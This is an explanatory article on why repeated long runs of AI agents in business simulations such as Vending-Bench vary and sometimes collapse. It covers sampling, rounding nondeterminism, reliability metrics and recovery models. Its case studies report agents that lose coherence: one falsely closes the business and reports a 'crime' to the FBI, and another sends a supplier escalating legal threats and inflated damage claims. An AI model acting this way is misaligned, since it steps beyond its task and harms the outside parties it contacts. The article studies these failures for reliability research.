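# Run-to-run variance and rare collapses in long-running AI agent evaluations

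## What repeated long runs measure

An AI agent is a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as sending an email, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Researchers test agents on long-horizon tasks, which take hundreds or thousands of actions that depend on one another. They repeat each test several times because the same model can do well in one attempt and badly in the next. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, had a range of models run a simulated vending machine business five times each, with a starting balance of $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with $2,218 on average. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

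Those results date from February 2025, and Anthropic has since released several much stronger generations of Claude models, so the figures are out of date. The gap between the average and the worst run still matters, because a person who leaves an agent in charge of a real business gets the result of one run, not the average of five.

A run, also called a trial, episode or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, with every attempt starting from the same point. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results when the same model repeats the same task under the same settings. A collapse is a run that stops functioning or loses nearly everything, not just one that scores below average. Tail reliability describes how often the worst failures happen and how severe they are.

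### Harness, context window and notes

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, returns their results, controls how much of the history the model reads and stores its notes. An agent evaluation tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a score reported for Claude is a score for Claude in one particular harness.

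A model's context window is the text it can process at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long runs produce far more text than the window holds, so the harness has to discard some of it. In most Vending-Bench experiments, the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step. The harness also let the agent keep notes outside the window in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it could search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never retrieved the long daily summaries it wrote to its scratchpad, but Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason.

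Other harnesses handle the overflow differently. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates online shops, and its harness deletes the oldest exchanges once the history passes 120,000 tokens. Up to 20 notes are stored separately and are not deleted. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a software company for 500 simulated days. Its harness wipes the history at the start of every simulated week and leaves the agent with its instructions and one memory file that it can edit.

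### How the vending simulation works

The agent in Vending-Bench starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. It finds products and wholesalers with a search engine and emails the wholesalers. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using information about real suppliers. To order, the agent must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive in the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they do.

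Stock can't be sold until it is moved from storage into the machine. The agent leaves this physical work to a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot and can fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what customers bought and whether it has new mail.

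The simulator uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets base sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Once a day, the simulator calculates the percentage difference between the agent's price and the reference price and combines it with the elasticity into a factor that multiplies base sales. Further multipliers cover the day of the week, the month and the weather. A good variety of products raises sales, and too much choice lowers them by up to half. The simulator then adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the stock in the machine.

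A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Because the limit is on messages, the number of simulated days varies with how many actions an agent takes per day. The score is the agent's final net worth: cash in hand, cash still inside the machine, and unsold stock valued at its wholesale price. Most runs took between five and ten hours of real time, which helps explain why there were only five per model.

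One person also did the task once, for five hours with no prior knowledge of it, and finished with $844. That was less than Sonnet's average but more than every model's worst run. A single attempt can't show how much human results would vary. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they tried, but Backlund and Petersson present this self-assessment only as a reason to expect a smaller spread.

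Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the successor, which runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The headline score is the year-end money balance, averaged over five runs.

### Three agents with the same average

Quite different sets of five runs can have the same average. The agents in the table below are invented. Each starts with $500, runs five times and averages exactly $1,000. Suppose a competent operator would end with about $1,200. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is roughly the typical distance between a run and the mean.

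| Invented agent | Final scores of five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady but weak | $960, $980, $1,000, $1,020, $1,040 | $1,000 | $32 | $960 |
| Uneven | $560, $610, $750, $1,210, $1,870 | $1,000 | $550 | $560 |
| Good, with one collapse | $20, $1,220, $1,240, $1,250, $1,270 | $1,000 | $548 | $20 |

The steady agent does worse than the competent operator in every run. It needs better business judgment, and protection against disasters would not help it. The uneven agent makes a profit in every run, but no one can predict whether the profit will be $60 or $1,370. The agent with one collapse beats the competent operator in four runs and loses nearly everything in the fifth.

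Reporting the standard deviation as well distinguishes the steady agent from the other two, but the figure is almost the same for the uneven agent, which never fails, and the agent that collapses. Readers need the individual scores, or at least the worst one, to tell those two apart.

Real evaluations produce all of these patterns. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put five recent models in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with three runs per model. Four of the models averaged less than a simple rule-based program for stock control, and none of their twelve runs beat it, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain the low averages. The standard deviation was 45.6% of the mean for Kimi K3 and around 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 were therefore about equally consistent, although GPT-6.1 Sol ended with three times the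 assets. No run collapsed, and all 15 finished above their starting capital. Three runs per model give only a rough idea of spread, and all of them took place in one simulated world.

In CEO-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol turned a starting balance of $1 million into $11.3 million in its best run, the second-best result of the 16 models tested, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run and list the bankruptcies alongside, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would take GPT-5.6 Sol for one of the safest choices.

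Collapses can also outnumber successes. In the original Vending-Bench, four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without selling anything. The fifth did well enough to raise the average to $572, a small profit over the starting balance.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue for keeping rare severe failures out of averages. They score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the consequences are. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their tests used customer-service and general-assistant tasks, which are much shorter than a simulated year of business,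 but the argument applies equally to collapses, so the collapse rate is best reported separately, next to the average.

### Loss of coherence and insolvency

One of the two ways a business simulation can end badly is a loss of coherence, in which the agent acts on false beliefs about its situation and stops pursuing the task. In Sonnet's $476 run, for example, the agent tried to restock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived, treated the resulting errors as a system failure and eventually declared the business closed. Its balance was only $24 below where it started, which equals twelve daily fees.

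In an insolvency, the agent keeps working but runs out of money, and the simulation ends. Two of the five GPT-5.5 runs in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt on day 17 of a 365-day year. A run ends after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so both agents must have overdrawn their accounts by about day 8. They had no sales revenue to spend by then, because customers' payments are held in escrow for nine days, and the agent must then withdraw them before it can spend them. No run by any of the 18 models had revenue ready to withdraw before day 15. GPT-5.5's other three runs went so well that it still had the third-highest average, with the bankruptcies included.

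The two are not always easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues found that most agents in CEO-Bench could use their tools correctly and write valid database queries, but often went bankrupt anyway. An agent that uses its tools correctly is still functioning, but it may not understand its cash position, and a poor forecast is also a kind of false picture. In practice, evaluators can distinguish the two by checking whether the agent was still trying to run the business when the money ran out. This usually requires reading the record of the run, because the final balance is not enough to tell.

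A simulation's rules also influence which kind of collapse shows up in the scores. In Vending-Bench, an agent that buys nothing can pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days out of its $500 opening balance. Among the stronger models, o3-mini's runs lasted longest, at 222 days. An agent that loses coherence early and leaves its money alone will therefore probably finish with a little less than $500, which looks harmless beside a bankruptcy even though the business has stopped entirely. A higher fee can turn the same lapse into a bankruptcy. When Backlund and Petersson raised the fee to $5 for GPT-4o mini, every run ended before day 100.

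Backlund and Petersson write that all models went bankrupt in some runs, yet the lowest net worth they list for any model is $157. These statements can both be true because net worth includes unsold stock, which cannot be used to pay the fee. A score well above zero therefore does not prove that a run stayed solvent.

### What a better average could mean

Backlund and Petersson would consider the benchmark saturated, meaning that it has little left to measure, once models reach a high net worth consistently and with low variance between runs. A model can make progress on one of these conditions without making progress on the other. If the invented agent with one collapse stopped collapsing, its average would rise from $1,000 to about $1,245 with no gain in business skill. If it instead learned to earn twice as much in its four good runs, its average would rise much further, but one run in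 five would still collapse.

The central question is therefore whether newer models improve the average run, the worst run or both. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on shorter tasks and found only small gains in overall reliability, despite large gains in accuracy. These results don't establish whether long runs follow the same pattern, which would require evidence from long runs.

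The answer also matters for judging danger. Backlund and Petersson note that much useful work, and many hypothetical scenarios in which AI causes harm, require an agent to acquire capital and manage resources. Frequent collapses seem to make an agent less dangerous, since a harmful plan that takes months could fail as easily as a vending business, but they offer less protection if somebody can start many runs and needs only one to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user never intended, so fewer collapses would not be good news in every respect.

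## Why the same model gets different results from the same start

In a repeated test, every run begins with the same instructions, tools and balance, but chance can still make the runs differ. The software usually picks the model's words partly at random, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can vary. Other language models may play the suppliers or customers, and their replies can vary too. The simulator also has random events. Small differences from any of these sources can grow because each action an agent takes changes what it reads next.

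### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is usually random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the odds favour the top-scoring token. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

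*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and passes the case to a human 20% of the time. At 0.5, the figures are 87% and 9%. At 2, the agent looks up the order less than half the time.

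The random picks come from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. Two copies of a model with the same seed and the same text will write the same words if their arithmetic is also exactly the same, but in practice it often differs.

### Rounding errors at temperature 0

The formula cannot divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0, software simply takes the top-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Much testing software relies on that assumption, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that it is often false.

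Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores a model gives to possible next tokens can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch which one scores higher.

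*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that standard software finished in 26. Researchers who test a commercial model through its maker's service usually cannot change the software it runs on.

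Rounding can also affect whether answers are right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model, which has 7 billion parameters and reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to zero when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of a less precise 16-bit format. In one case where two answers diverged, the top two candidate words had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from one 16-bit type to another on the same hardware. Outputs differed for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test.

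The two groups disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel calculations on the chip finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because rerunning the same batch gives exactly the same result. The 1,000 identical texts are good evidence that batch size was the cause in Thinking Machines' experiment. Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied batch size and hardware, so their results fit either explanation.

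### Other language models and simulated events

In many simulations, a second language model plays the people the agent deals with. In Vending-Bench, for example, two agents that send a wholesaler the same enquiry may get different replies. Fan and colleagues reduced this problem in E-Commerce Bench by using fixed rules to set every price and concession, so that the language model only puts them into words.

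When a language model does the grading, its judgments can also vary from run to run. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve pictures and simulated phone apps, with GPT-5.4 playing the user and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They repeated the whole test three times for two models, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. They then had the judge grade one fixed set of recorded runs three times, and the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Three repeats give only rough figures, but much of the small spread may have come from the judge rather than the agents. Business simulations that score agents by their final balance avoid this problem.

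The simulator adds its own randomness, such as the noise in Vending-Bench's daily sales. Most simulators generate this randomness from a seed, which is separate from any seed the model uses to pick words.

### How early differences spread

A different token may only change the wording of an answer in an ordinary chat, but it can change an agent's next action. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, an agent queries a database for "active" records in one run and for "active" or "pending" records in another. It gets different data back in each run and bases its next decisions on that data.

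Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how often this happens. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a software project and automated tests check the result. They tested three models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0, and ran every combination ten times on the full set, for a total of 60,000 runs.

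The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

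Overall scores also varied. Across the ten repeats of each combination, the highest and lowest percentages of tasks solved were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A new model's two-point lead over an old one may therefore be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that researchers need about nine full repeats per agent to reliably detect a real two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

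Setting the temperature to 0 did not make results more consistent. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and harness and stayed the same in the other two, although ten repeats are too few to show that temperature 0 makes results less consistent. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues expect early differences to matter more on longer tasks, but they did not test this. Their harnesses also kept the whole history, whereas harnesses for year-long simulations have to discard some of it.

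### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe how much an agent's success on a task depends on luck. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*

Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from recorded attempts. If an agent made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates are

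pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten attempts. Any five of those attempts must include a success, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain nothing but successes, so pass^5 is 22%.

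In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In a typical set of five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so its results would vary between attempts on 37% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4% chance of success each time, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were beyond it.

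Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can run an agent five times, test the results and keep one that works. Someone who lets an agent run a shop for five years, and needs every year to go well, should look at pass^5.

### Why one long run can vary by thousands of dollars

A benchmark score is an average over many separate tasks, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. An agent with a 34.4% chance of solving a single task scores either 0% or 100% on it, with a standard deviation of about 47 points. Averaging over *N* independent tasks divides the standard deviation by √*N*, which gives about 2 points for 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in the same harness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A figure below 2 is expected because tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to the spread.

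The number of tasks in Ma and colleagues' test similarly helps explain why their results varied by only about a point. In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system for agents on 1,540 questions about long conversations, and repeated the test six times at temperature 0. The scores ranged from 77.86% to 78.70%, a difference of 13 questions. In the smallest category, with 96 questions, they ranged from 43.75% to 50%, a difference of only six questions.

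A year-long business run produces one score, and there are no scores from other tasks to average it with. The run contains many decisions, but they are not independent. An agent that wastes its money in the first month has less to spend on stock in the second. Small differences in skill or luck can also compound. Suppose two agents each start with $500 and reinvest everything they earn. If one grows its business by 5% a week and the other by 6%, they end the year with about $6,300 and $10,300.

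Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs in Vending-Bench averaged $2,218, and the worst finished with $476. At least one run must therefore have finished with $2,650 or more, so the best and worst runs were more than $2,100 apart, over four times the starting balance.

### Separating the world from the agent

An agent can have a bad year because it made poor decisions or because customers bought less. The law of total variance separates these causes. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a score *Y* in a simulated world *W*,

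Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *W*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *W*])

The first term is the variance between runs in the same world, averaged over all worlds, and is the part due to the agent. The second term measures how much the agent's average score varies from one world to another, and is the part due to the world.

The two agents in this table are invented. The worlds are equally likely, and so are the two results an agent can get in each world.

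| Invented agent | Results in world 1 | Results in world 2 | Variance due to the agent | Variance due to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 or $1,100 | $400 or $600 | 10,000 | 62,500 |
| B | $400 or $1,100 | $600 or $900 | 72,500 | 0 |

Agent A's results are always $100 away from its average for that world, which gives a variance of 100², or 10,000. Its averages for the two worlds, $1,000 and $500, are each $250 from the overall average of $750, which adds 250², or 62,500. Agent B can get the same four results but average $750 in both worlds, so none of its variance comes from differences between the worlds. Both agents have a total variance of 72,500 and a standard deviation of about $269. Someone who saw only the four scores could not tell that agent A's results depend mostly on market conditions, while agent B's vary widely even under the same conditions.

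To separate variation between runs from variation between worlds, researchers need several worlds and several runs in at least some of them. AutoVend used only one world, so the spread in its results cannot show how an agent would cope with different conditions. *CEO Arena* (2026) has AI-run companies compete in the same market for 500 days. Its main test ran nine line-ups of companies in each of three differently seeded worlds, and two further rounds repeated all nine line-ups in one of those worlds. Researchers can therefore compare the variation between repeats in one world with the variation between worlds. However, a company's result can also change between repeats because its rivals acted differently.

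Running an agent only a few times in each world also makes the world seem to affect its score more than it does. If agent B had only one run in each world, its scores might be $1,100 and $600, and the second world would seem much harder.

### What a fixed seed holds constant

A simulator's seed fixes the starting conditions and the series of random numbers. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on questions about a simulated company, and the same specification and seed always produce the same company and the same answer. Changing the seed from 42 to 43 switched the question to a different customer.

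Two runs with the same seed can still diverge once the agents act differently. Suppose the seed makes day 40 unusually busy in a vending simulation. Both agents face the same demand, but an agent with a full machine has excellent sales while one with an empty machine sells nothing. Similarly, a supplier played by a language model responds to the email it receives, and the simulator seed can't make it send the same reply to two different emails.

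The random events may also change between runs. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a seed reproduces the same random choices only if the program makes the same number of draws in the same order. Suppose a simulator draws one random number for each delivery and one for each product's daily sales, all from a single series. If an agent places one extra order, it uses an extra number, and every later event gets a different number than it otherwise would have. Some of the variance that seems to come from the agent then comes from the simulated world. Developers can avoid this by giving each type of event on each day its own seed, so that demand on day 40 is the same whatever the agent ordered before.

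Results can differ between runs even when customers and suppliers follow fixed rules. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in some runs and did very well in others.

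## How a single run falls apart

Most chance differences between runs do no lasting harm. In a loss of coherence, however, a small mistake grows until the agent stops doing its job. The Vending-Bench traces (message-by-message records of its runs) suggest a typical sequence. The agent misreads something minor, forms a false belief about its situation, and acts as if it were true. These actions become part of the history that the model reads at later steps, so the model keeps encountering the false belief and the agent does not return to its task.

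### The delivery that came later in the day

According to Backlund and Petersson, different models usually failed in the same way. When an agent orders stock, it receives a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods are in storage, although they may not arrive until later that day. It tells the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the products aren't there.

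At this point, the agent has lost nothing. A person would wait for the email announcing the delivery or check the storage again later. The agents instead looked for a bigger problem, and what they found differed from run to run. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet reports a crime

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $476 run was its shortest, at about 18 simulated days. After the restocking errors, the agent wrongly assumed that it would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It still had nearly all of its $500 and could have paid the fee for months, but it acted as though it had only days left. At message 190, it searched the web for emergency contacts. Three messages later, it wrote to an "Executive Team" that did not exist, and at message 245 it gave notice that the business was closing.

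The simulation has no way to close the business, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent treated the fee as an unauthorised charge, and at message 359 it emailed the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". Whenever the agent replies without using a tool, the harness sends a standard reminder to continue the mission. The agent answered these reminders by insisting that the business was dead. Its later replies were written as entries in a crime database and then as announcements about the laws of physics, and its last message, number 1,076, was empty.

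Some of what the agent wrote was accurate. At message 411, it gave its remaining balance as $476, and the balance was still $476 when the run ended more than 600 messages later. It probably didn't change because the agent had stopped using tools, and only tool calls advance the simulated clock. If so, no more days passed, no sales report or email could reach the agent, and the reminder was the only new text it received from outside.

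### Other runs that went wrong

The worst o3-mini run also began with goods still in transit. The agent tried to find someone who could resolve the supposed problem. Later, it began to describe its tool calls in ordinary sentences, such as "Advancing the simulation to the next day", instead of writing them in a format the harness could execute. Nothing happened, the reminder arrived, and the model wrote almost the same sentence again. It made no valid tool call for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its limit of 2,000. Moving to the next day was a sensible plan, and the agent only needed to correct the format.

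A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its storage once, before its order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods arrived later, but the agent emailed the supplier every day with increasingly severe threats. Its early messages gave 30 days' notice of legal action. A later one gave one second and demanded a refund of $272.50, $154 for 77 days of fees, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business. The claim eventually reached $54,520.50. The agent had calculated the fees correctly, but checking its storage again would have ended the dispute. Meanwhile, the real daily fee was using up its money.

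In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent did not understand how to stock the machine and blamed its poor sales on the location. It looked into permits for a new site and arranged meetings with vendors. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent misunderstood a delivery and gave up, writing that it was down to its "last few dollars" when it still had about half its starting balance.

### A run that recovered

A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it was begging for something else to do and offering to search for cat videos. By message 1,002, it had begun writing a story about itself listlessly checking its inbox. At message 1,081, it noticed that an email it had already seen was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so the products must have arrived since then. The agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine and made some sales.

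The agent took more than 800 messages to recover, although it needed no new skill and the email that corrected it was not new. It only had to compare its belief with a record it had not written itself. Backlund and Petersson describe such recoveries as rare but give no number.

### Whether the history keeps the agent in error

The traces show the agents repeating false beliefs. They do not prove that the repetition prevented recovery, because Backlund and Petersson did not rerun the failed attempts with an edited history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that kind of experiment on a much simpler task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones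 that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so the length of the history had a separate effect. Past errors affected larger models just as much, but did not affect models that reason before they answer. This resistance may not carry over to business simulations, where OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, repeated the same useless sentence for most of a run.

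Past mistakes can also draw a model to a particular wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models by putting wrong answers into conversations about difficult multiple-choice questions. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated a mistake from the conversation more than 75% of the time. The researchers picked these mistakes at random, so the models were not simply repeating errors they already favoured. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones.

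Backlund and Petersson saw something similar in a real vending business that their company, Andon Labs, set up at Anthropic's offices. The company later added a second agent as the business's chief executive, and the two agents sometimes spent all night exchanging messages, which became existential and religious. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Petersson guesses that the context had filled up with the agents' own words and contained little from the outside world. This explanation would also fit the later part of the Sonnet run. In the same interview, Backlund blames very full context windows for the original collapses, although the data in their paper do not support that as the only cause.

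### Sensible actions based on a false picture

Haiku's correct arithmetic in a mistaken dispute is an example of a wider pattern. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, scored each action an agent took as 1 if it was valid and 0 if it was not. They then subtracted a second score, from 0 to 1, for how closely the agent's implied picture of the task matched the true state. A result near 1 means that the agent is taking valid actions while its picture of the task is almost entirely wrong. The difference was between 0.62 and 0.68 in an airline customer-service test. On general-assistant questions, it reached 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions.

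An evaluator who checks only whether each action is allowed would therefore miss many derailed agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that kept a written counter while working through a series of simple steps. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the counter far more than the work on each step.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures from more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models into seven overlapping types. In one example, an agent tries a command it lacks permission to run, misses the error, and issues further commands that depend on a change that never happened. The vending agents made much the same mistake when they tried to sell goods that had not arrived.

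### How typical the sequence is

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each in the main test but published excerpts from only six runs. One was Sonnet's best run, and they chose some of the others for being especially clear or worrying. They based their statement that failures "usually" began with a misunderstood delivery on a wider reading of the traces, but they do not report how many runs failed in each way.

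Other research suggests that long runs also fail in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that planning errors and memory problems, such as forgetting a constraint, became dominant as tasks grew longer. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Even in Vending-Bench, o3-mini lost some time without any obvious false belief. In its best run, it went through periods of skipping from one day to the next without restocking or contacting suppliers.

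Counting collapses across thousands of runs requires an automatic test. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose one based on entropy, a measure of how mixed an agent's recent tool calls are. If *pᵢ* is the share of the last five calls that went to tool *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

The entropy of five tool calls ranges from 0, when all five use the same tool, to about 1.61, when each uses a different one. A run counts as a "meltdown" when its entropy passes a set threshold and has also risen sharply. Khanal and colleagues applied this test to 23,392 runs by ten open-source models. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies.

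These rates are weak evidence about collapses like those in Vending-Bench. The test would probably miss o3-mini's collapse, because the model made no tool calls to measure. It would probably also miss an agent that emails the same supplier every day, because its entropy is low, even though Khanal and colleagues include looping over the same calls in their description of a meltdown.

### A model of derailing and recovering

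A simple model separates how often an agent goes wrong from how long it stays wrong. Suppose that an agent is either working or derailed. On each day, a working agent derails with probability *h*, and a derailed agent recovers with probability *r*. Let *D* be the long-run share of days on which the agent is derailed. Over a long period, derailments and recoveries must balance:

(1 − *D*) × *h* = *D* × *r*, so *D* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

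Derailments last 1/*r* days on average, and the chance that one lasts more than 30 days is (1 − *r*)³⁰. In the table, *h* is always 1%.

| Daily chance of recovery (*r*) | Average length of a derailment | Long-run share of days derailed | Chance that a derailment lasts more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 days | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 20 days | 16.7% | 21% |
| 1% | 100 days | 50% | 74% |
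| 0.1% | 1,000 days | 90.9% | 97% |
| 0 | never ends | 100% | 100% |

All five agents are equally likely to make a first error on a working day. The agent in the top row derails three or four times a year, more often than the agent in the bottom row, which never recovers and so can derail only once. But the top agent is usually back at work within a week, and its derailments may not be visible in its final balance. Better recovery can therefore prevent collapses even if first errors remain as common.

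Recovering from a derailment can also matter more than avoiding one. If the agent with a 1% chance of recovery became ten times less likely to derail, it would still spend 9.1% of its days derailed, almost twice the top agent's share.

The model holds the daily recovery rate *r* constant but, judging by the traces, recovery may become less likely as the agent's own statements fill its context. If the agent stops using tools and the simulated clock stands still, a daily rate is also meaningless, and researchers would have to count recoveries per message instead. Recovery does not restore the money already lost.

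### Measured recovery rates

Rahman and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the same calculation, with steps in place of days. Human annotators labelled each step in the software and computer-use runs as correct or wrong. In the software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. This makes *h* 3.0% and *r* 59.6%, so by the formula 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. For computer use, the error rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, which give a long-run share of 11.2%.

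A model with two states fits the clustering of errors better than one in which every step has the same chance of error. Song and Cai reached a similar conclusion about simulated retail customer service. But an agent can take a correct step without having repaired the earlier damage. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct.

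Agents recovered the whole task much less often. After a first mistake, they solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but succeeded only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery figures as only indicative because they come from smaller samples. Most of the runs were also short, averaging about 30 steps for software and computer use.

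False beliefs do not always last. Song and Cai found that agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, left incorrect states quickly. The agents often left correct states too, so recovering quickly did not make them reliable.

### What is known about newer models

In the Latent Space interview, Backlund says that the models in the first Vending-Bench "crashed out earlier" and that current ones "survive the full year all the time". Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 also tests agents with delayed deliveries. Backlund's remark is good evidence of progress, but he gives no counts. Survival also does not show whether the agents have stopped making the old mistake or now recover from it quickly. Researchers would have to count first errors and recoveries in the traces to find out.

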